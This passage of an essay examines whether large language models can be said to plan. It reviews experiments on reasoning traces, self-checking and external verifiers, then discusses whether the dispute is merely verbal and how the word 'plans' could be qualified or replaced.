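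The maze results and the mathematics results can both be true. Valmeekam and colleagues showed that a model can learn to do without a meaningful trace if its training never gives it one, while Scalena and colleagues showed that models with ordinary training do depend on parts of what they write. The two cases aren't sharply distinct, though. Kambhampati's group also fine-tuned existing Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, and found that training on incorrect steps with correct answers worked better than training on correct steps. By contrast, *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a failed attempt to train models on shortened traces. The researchers suspect that shortening the traces removed useful corrections and information that later steps relied on.

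Block tasks suit this question better than mathematics questions because a program can check every statement in the trace. Suppose a model working on the three-block task writes "A is on B", and researchers change this to "B is clear". If the model then starts its answer with "pick up B", it is using the edited statement. If it still takes A off B first, it is relying on the prompt or on its activations.

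The disagreement over whether a model's written steps produce its answers is real, but it explains less of the opposed verdicts on planning than one might expect. Kambhampati could still say that the model had retrieved the steps even if they produced every answer, and an optimist could still say that the model searches internally even if they produced none. So unless one of the parties has based their verdict on the written steps, this disagreement fails Chalmers's test for being part of the original dispute.

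### Finding mistakes without a checker

Kambhampati's demand for guarantees raises the remaining question of whether a model can recognise its own bad action sequences. If it could, it could keep trying until it had a good one, and it would need an outside program less. In 2023, he saw no reason to expect this. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but he argued that this is irrelevant to a system that retrieves its answers instead of solving for them. Someone who thinks models work out their answers should therefore expect them to check better than they generate, and a sceptic should not.

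How good would the checking have to be? Suppose each attempt is valid with probability *p*, the model accepts a valid attempt with probability *a* and an invalid one with probability *f*, and it tries again until it accepts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the accepted answer is valid is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a model accepts all of its valid attempts and one in ten of its invalid ones. If half its attempts are valid, about 91% of the answers it accepts will be valid. If only one attempt in a hundred is valid, about 9% will be. The same checking ability works well on easy tasks and poorly on hard ones, because on hard tasks the model usually accepts an invalid attempt before it produces a valid one.

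The early results supported Kambhampati. GPT-4 got worse at map-colouring when it checked its own solutions (see the section on criteria). On block tasks, his group later found that self-checking raised accuracy from 40% to 55%, but an outside checker raised it to 87%.

In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) got much better results with models from October 2024. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for an action sequence, then asked it to check each action in turn by looking up the action's conditions, deciding whether they held and writing out the next state. If the model rejected its sequence, it tried again with its earlier attempts and criticisms in its context.

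| Task | No checking | Model checks itself | Outside checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to five blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| The same, renamed | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Deliveries | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |

For the block tasks, the model checked each sequence five times and took a majority vote, which helped it nearly as much as a perfect checker would have. On the renamed tasks, even a perfect checker helped no more than the model's own checking, so the model's main trouble there was producing a valid sequence at all. Most of its remaining checking mistakes were accepting bad sequences, and it hardly ever rejected a good one.

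The instructions accounted for most of the improvement. On tasks with three to seven blocks, accuracy rose from about 56% to nearly 80% with the full instructions. When the researchers removed the rules and only asked the model to verify the sequence step by step, accuracy was 57.5%. So the model could follow a checking procedure written out for it, but it did not carry one out on its own. This is some evidence against the view that checking should be no easier than generating, though a sceptic can credit part of the improvement to the people who wrote the instructions.

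An experiment from October 2026 had the opposite result. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues added a critic to agents that acted one step at a time. The critic, a second call to the same model, had to approve each action before the agent took it. Forbidden actions ended 66% of attempts with the critic and 67% without it. The critic rejected some proposals, but each rejection used up part of a limited budget, and the share of attempts that ran out of budget rose from 0.6% to 15%.

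Both studies used GPT-4o. Bohnet and colleagues raised its score on block tasks from 43% to 64%, but with Miro-Lopez-Feliu's critic its score on a mixture of tasks fell from 40% to 35%. The studies differed in both their tasks and their method of checking. Bohnet's instructions made the model write out every state in turn, while the critic judged a single action from the record of the conversation and could not look up the current state. The claim that GPT-4o can check its own work is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the model checks.

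An improvement after self-criticism may also have nothing to do with finding mistakes. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, asked DeepSeek V3 for routes across a simple grid with two rooms. It never reached the goal in a single attempt. When it criticised and revised its route up to five times, it succeeded 44% of the time. When it instead made five separate attempts and took the most common answer, without any criticism, it succeeded 45% of the time. Researchers who want to show that a model detects errors need to compare self-criticism with repeated attempts in this way.

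Kumar and Cohen reached 89% with a different method. During preparation, they used a program to find the first forbidden move in each of 60 practice attempts, then added the correct list of moves for the square where it occurred to the prompt. The model then needed no checker on new tasks. Most of its failures had come from breaking rules, so learning to avoid this helped more than checking for it afterwards.

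Newer open models also differ considerably in how well they find faults. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), models wrote formal descriptions of tasks, used a program to find a solution, and then checked the result for faults. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, 8.5% of the final plans contained actions that could not be carried out. With another model, which often missed such faults, the figure was 29.2%.

These results don't show how well the strongest models check their own work. Three of them solved every sliding puzzle in Cheng and Ling's October test, so there were no mistakes for them to catch. Reading their traces doesn't settle the question either. Scalena and colleagues found that models often write that they are rechecking an answer after the commitment boundary, when the recheck has little effect. Zhao and colleagues describe a model that wrote a correct check of its work and then gave the wrong answer.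 Steering a model's activations at that step sometimes made it use a check it would otherwise have ignored.

A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could collect valid and invalid sequences that a model had produced, ask it to judge each one in a fresh conversation, and compare its judgments with VAL's. They would need to include renamed tasks that the model usually fails, and to report both how often it accepted invalid sequences and how often it was right overall. The outcome should matter to the original dispute at least for Kambhampati, because he demands guarantees.

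### Where the four questions stand

The evidence has advanced further on some of these questions than on others, and most experiments on traces and self-checking used models weaker than the best models of late 2026.

| Question | State | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Do models work out action sequences from the rules, or assemble them from remembered material? | Moving. One small model learned methods that did not transfer at all. The newest models' successes are harder to explain as memory. | Their success on randomly invented kinds of task, compared with familiar tasks of equal difficulty |
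| Does fixed computation per token rule out solving hard tasks? | Settled as a general argument. It limits direct answers to large, hard tasks, but does not show that models with traces only remember. | For what remains open, whether longer traces let a model solve larger tasks that have no simple recipe |
| Do the written steps produce the answer? | Moving. Some steps matter a great deal and many hardly matter. Most of the evidence on large models is from mathematics. | Whether a false statement inserted into a trace changes the actions that follow |
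| Can a model reliably find errors in its own action sequences? | Untested on the strongest models. Some older ones can do it on easy tasks with detailed instructions. | How often the strongest models accept their own invalid sequences, especially on tasks they usually fail |

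## Whether the choice of definition matters

A sceptic and an optimist may set out all their disagreements about the models themselves and still disagree about whether to call what a model does "planning". The remaining dispute is merely verbal only if nothing they care about depends on the word, and sometimes a good deal does. Chalmers mentions a Monty Python sketch in which a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. Whether contradiction counts as an argument is a question about a word, but the answer determines whether he got what he paid for. A firm that buys software because it "plans deliveries" could be in a similar position.

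Words also have associations that a definition doesn't remove. Once a community calls an act "torture" or "terrorism", people's attitudes to the act change, even though a philosopher can easily distinguish two senses of either word. "Plans" has milder, mostly flattering associations, so people who apply the word to a model, or refuse to, may be trying to influence how others regard it.

### Arguing about a word by using it

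Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, describe how people can argue about a word without saying so. Two cooks taste a chili. One says it is spicy and the other says it isn't, though they agree about how it tastes. They are arguing about how hot a dish has to be to count as spicy, which matters to them because cooks stop adding spice once they agree that a dish is spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which speakers use a word to argue for a particular way of using it.

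Reporting a standard is different. Suppose a visitor at a party asks what counts as tall in this country, and the host nods towards the physicist Richard Feynman and says, "Feynman is tall." The visitor can already see Feynman's height, so the host is telling the visitor how people there use "tall", and could be wrong about it. The cooks have no settled standard to report.

Plunkett and Sundell also discuss an argument on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Everyone knew the horse's record. They think the speakers meant different things by "athlete" and each argued for their own meaning, perhaps because they disagreed about whether a horse deserves that sort of honour. If so, people who mean different things by a word can still have a genuine disagreement about how to use it.

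Some of what the sceptics write about planning fits this description. Kambhampati's phrase "as normally understood" is more like the remark about Feynman, since he is claiming to report an existing standard. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), by his group, likewise says that researchers have mostly studied planning as "an inference on world and reward models", meaning that a planner works out what its actions would do and how good the results would be.

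But Kambhampati ends his 2024 essay with a different kind of reason. He says language models are already so useful for retrieval "that we don't need to ascribe questionable reasoning/planning capabilities to them". This is easier to read as advice about what to call the models' abilities than as a factual claim that retrieval is enough to explain their performance. He is discussing how to use the models, and whether a model plans can't depend on whether anybody needs to say so. His group has also argued openly about wording, in the position paper that objects to calling intermediate tokens "reasoning" or "thinking". Because that argument is open, it is not a metalinguistic negotiation in Plunkett and Sundell's sense, but it shows that the group cares about how people talk as well as about what the models do.

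The optimists do less of this. Corrêa and colleagues adopted the specialists' definition of planning and changed their conclusion when the scores changed. Maar and colleagues describe the same rhyming behaviour as Ma and Rui, but in different words. These two groups are a more likely case, though both define their terms and neither argues that the other's usage is worse.

Even when the two sides are negotiating over how to use the word "planning", one side may have poor reasons for its preferred usage. The choice of definition matters for three main reasons: it affects readers, some definitions may be more useful in science than others, and the word may refer to a real kind of process.

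### What readers infer

Someone who hears that a model plans may infer that its plans will work, that it has considered what would happen, or that it wants something. Only the second is close to what most researchers mean. Gemma-2-2B sometimes prepared for an answer that was wrong, so preparation does not guarantee reliability. None of the experiments in this dispute tested whether a model wants anything.

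In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) raise this worry about other words. They think that "memory" causes little confusion because it has separate histories in computing and psychology, and that "learning" is broad enough to cover machines. They are more concerned about terms such as "awareness", "agency" and "theory of mind", which can lead readers to conclusions about a system's moral or intellectual status. For example, researchers have credited some AI systems with "imagination", which an incautious reader might take to mean that the systems have human powers of insight.

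Shevlin and Halina do not discuss planning, and it is hard to say how they would classify it. It resembles "memory" in that AI researchers have been building programs called planners for decades. It also resembles "agency", because people who make plans usually have aims of their own.

In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that the AI industry and AI researchers benefit from such misunderstandings. Many ordinary words have several related senses, and this is usually harmless. It becomes what they call "glosslighting" when people use a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, let it suggest its ordinary sense, and can retreat to the technical one when challenged. One of their examples is *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which popularised the technique. Despite its title, the paper left open whether the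 model was "actually 'reasoning'". On their account, glosslighting doesn't require an intention to deceive; it is enough that the misunderstanding is foreseeable and that institutions reward the language that causes it.

They include "planning / deliberation" in a list of similar terms but don't analyse it, so applying their argument to planning is an inference. The argument seems to fit some advertising. They quote a statement on a Google page that AI agents "show reasoning, planning, and memory". A customer might understand "planning" in the everyday sense, while the company could say it meant only the modest sense used in the survey *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), where planning generally means dividing a task into smaller ones and then reviewing the result. The argument fits the studies of rhyme less well, since several of them define planning first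 and then test for it as defined.

The charge of glosslighting also assumes that the systems lack what the everyday word implies. If a model did work out the consequences of its actions before choosing one, a reader who took "plans" in its ordinary sense would be right about that. So LaCroix and colleagues' argument can't show that "plans" is the wrong word for a model, because that depends on the evidence about the model.

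A denial can mislead in the same way, although LaCroix and colleagues don't consider this. Someone who reads in late 2026 that "LLMs can't plan" may conclude that no current model can produce a long plan that works, which is false. If challenged, a sceptic can then retreat to the narrower claim that the models can't guarantee that their plans will work, or say that the denial was only about older models.

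It is unclear how often readers draw these conclusions. Shevlin and Halina argue that readers are likely to draw them, but report no experiments. Kambhampati cites a news story about people who bought travel guides produced largely by language models, "mistaking them for usable plans". Those buyers did suffer from unchecked output, but they would have been just as disappointed if the contents had been called "itineraries" instead of "plans".

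Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, notes that saying things like "my phone thinks we're in the car park" is harmless because nobody takes them literally. He thinks the danger is greater with language models because they behave much more like people. His examples are words such as "knows" and "believes". "Plans" may be less misleading, since people already talk about route planners without assuming they have intentions. An experiment could test this by giving two groups of readers the same description of a model, with and without the word "plans", and asking how far they would trust the model with a new task.

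### Which definition is most useful in science?

Even if no reader were misled, scientists might have reason to prefer one definition, because a good scientific term should help them predict and explain things. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) gives an example of the problem with a loose definition. BERT, an early language model, scored almost as well as people on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, in which it had to choose the statement that fitted an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the statements helped give away the answer. When they altered the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing. Anyone who had taken its first score as proof of comprehension would have expected a much higher score on the altered test.

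A demanding definition can encourage people to look for such shortcuts. Shevlin and Halina describe how this happened in research on animals. In 1978 the psychologists Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, meaning the ability to attribute goals, knowledge and beliefs to others. Other researchers realised that an animal could pass some of the tests with a simple rule about behaviour, such as expecting others to go to a container if they were there when food was put in it. Psychologists therefore designed experiments that could distinguish following such a rule from having a theory of mind.

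AI researchers have since built a neural network that passes a traditional theory-of-mind test after learning only from examples of behaviour. Shevlin and Halina say that psychologists would call what the network does "behaviour reading". They think this makes the result more interesting, because it shows that behaviour reading is enough to pass the test. In the dispute over planning, the sceptics' renamed tasks similarly helped to show what is enough to pass a planning test.

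The objection is that the definition contributed little. The psychologists needed two explanations that made different predictions, and they could have called them anything. Chalmers accepts that analysing a concept can lead to real progress, as it did with the mathematical concept of a limit. But he thinks this was progress because mathematicians needed limits to define continuous functions and derivatives, and they discovered what could serve that purpose.

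The most useful definition may also depend on the question. Someone studying how a model chooses between "a" and "an" will want to know whether it represents the next noun in advance, while someone who schedules deliveries will want to know how often its plans are valid. Shevlin and Halina suggest that for some purposes a new term would be better than any borrowed from human psychology. Machine vision, for example, usually needs many more training examples than human vision and makes mistakes that people would not, but it can be faster and more accurate at some kinds of classification. They think a new concept might capture these differences better than "perception" does. A new concept could also describe how language models solve planning tasks better than "planning" does.

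Researchers still need to know what their colleagues mean. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, say that people use "reasoning" and "understanding" in such different ways that they "risk talking past one another". They add that unstated assumptions affect which evidence researchers consider relevant. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of 480 natural-language processing researchers on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". About 51% agreed that it could and 49% disagreed, but the figures can't show how much of this split was about the models and how much was about what counts as non-trivial. A survey on whether language models plan would have the same problem unless it defined "plan".

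### Whales, fish and planning

In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, though he acknowledges that, unlike other fish, it has lungs and warm blood. Chalmers thinks Ishmael and the biologist Linnaeus may disagree only about the word. Ishmael uses "fish" for animals that resemble typical fish on the surface, and Linnaeus uses it for a scientific category.

But many people who called whales fish did not know what Ishmael knew. If they meant "fish" to name a real biological group, whatever its members turned out to have in common, they were mistaken about whales. The parties to the planning dispute may likewise be trying to name a real kind of process. They might use "planning" for whatever happens in clear cases, such as when a chess player works out a sequence of moves or a classical planner solves a block task. One side could then be wrong about whether language models do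 the same thing, even if both sides used the word competently.

Kambhampati sometimes writes as though he has such a process in mind. He says he is not interested in whether language models can "fake reasoning" by producing correct answers from memory and patterns, and he asks whether GPT-4 is "actually doing/searching for plans". The word "fake" suggests that there is a real process and that a model can produce correct answers without it. On this view, an optimist who replied that planning involves nothing more than correct answers would be wrong about planning, not just using the word differently.

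This argument depends on the clear cases of planning sharing a process, and they may not. A classical planner searches, while a strong chess player often recognises a good move at once. If these are different processes, nothing about the world makes one of them the real meaning of "planning". Chalmers expects this for most philosophical terms. He thinks, for example, that several things deserve to be called genes because they play different roles, though he accepts that in rare cases one thing may play all the roles best.

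Mitchell and Krakauer similarly suggest that language models may have a new mode of understanding, suited to problems that require enormous amounts of recorded knowledge, whereas human understanding is better for problems where knowledge is limited but the causes are clear. There may also be several useful kinds of planning. Adapting remembered solutions might work best for routine deliveries, and search might work best for unfamiliar puzzles.

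Even if the clear cases of planning share a single process, the earlier reply to Sassarini applies. Sceptics and optimists can investigate whether language models have that process without first settling the definition.

### Rewriting one sentence

The effect on readers is therefore the best reason to care about the word. The sentence "the model plans its answer" could describe a couplet whose rhyme the model prepared in advance, a reasoning trace that compares several moves, or a high score on block tasks. The table shows three ways a writer could improve the sentence, using the rhyme as the example.

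| Remedy | The sentence after the change | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the word | "The model represents the rhyme word before it starts the line, and changing that representation changes the line." | Both sides can accept it, and the reader learns what the researchers found | It is longer, and its connection with other research on planning is less obvious |
| Qualify the word | "The model plans its answer, in the sense that it prepares for the rhyme before it starts the line." | It keeps the familiar word and says what it means | People may repeat the first half without the second |
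| Fix one standard meaning | "The model plans its answer", where "plans" always means comparing the likely results of different actions before choosing one | The sentence means the same thing in every paper, and tests can show whether it is true | It no longer fits the rhyme experiment, and most readers won't know the definition |

Dropping the word "planning" is safest when its replacement describes an observation. A replacement that describes how models work in general can introduce its own theory. LaCroix and colleagues list plainer descriptions for loaded AI terms, though not for "planning". Their description of "reasoning" begins with "multi-step pattern completion over learned representations". Many sceptics would accept that, but an optimist could object that using it assumes the answer to the question in dispute. Millière and Buckner warn against a related mistake, which they call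 the redescription fallacy. It is the inference that because developers train a model to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all the model does. Replacing "the model plans its answer" with "the model predicts a likely answer" would encourage this inference.

Qualifying the word "plan" suits a writer who wants to connect a finding with other work. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, takes a similar approach to "belief", saying he would rather ask how people use words, or should use them, than what things really are. In his view, "belief" needs fewer caveats as developers give a system more abilities, such as processing images, running code and controlling a robot. For planning, a comparable range might run from a model that answers directly to one that acts, observes the result and revises its next steps. A writer could then drop some qualifications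 as the evidence improved.

The weakness of this remedy is that qualifications get lost. LaCroix and colleagues argue that scare quotes and footnotes don't excuse a misleading term, and the chain-of-thought paper illustrates this well, because its caveat is not in the title. A qualification is harder to lose when it is part of the claim, as when *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* says that models can't plan "in the autonomous mode".

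A standard meaning would be the most useful remedy if everyone adopted it, but that is unlikely. Astronomers could change the definition of "planet" because they have an international body that votes on definitions. Specialists in automated planning and researchers who study hidden activations share no such body. Two of the 2023 works already used different standards, one based on predicting the results of actions and the other on dividing up tasks. Choosing between them now could also commit researchers to an unhelpful definition. A single benchmark can still have its own definition of planning, as long as nobody treats its scores as a measure of planning in general.

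Most researchers would do best to qualify "plans" in the sentence where they use it and to leave it out of their titles. "Language models prepare for rhymes in advance" is only three words longer than "Language models can plan" and much harder to misunderstand.
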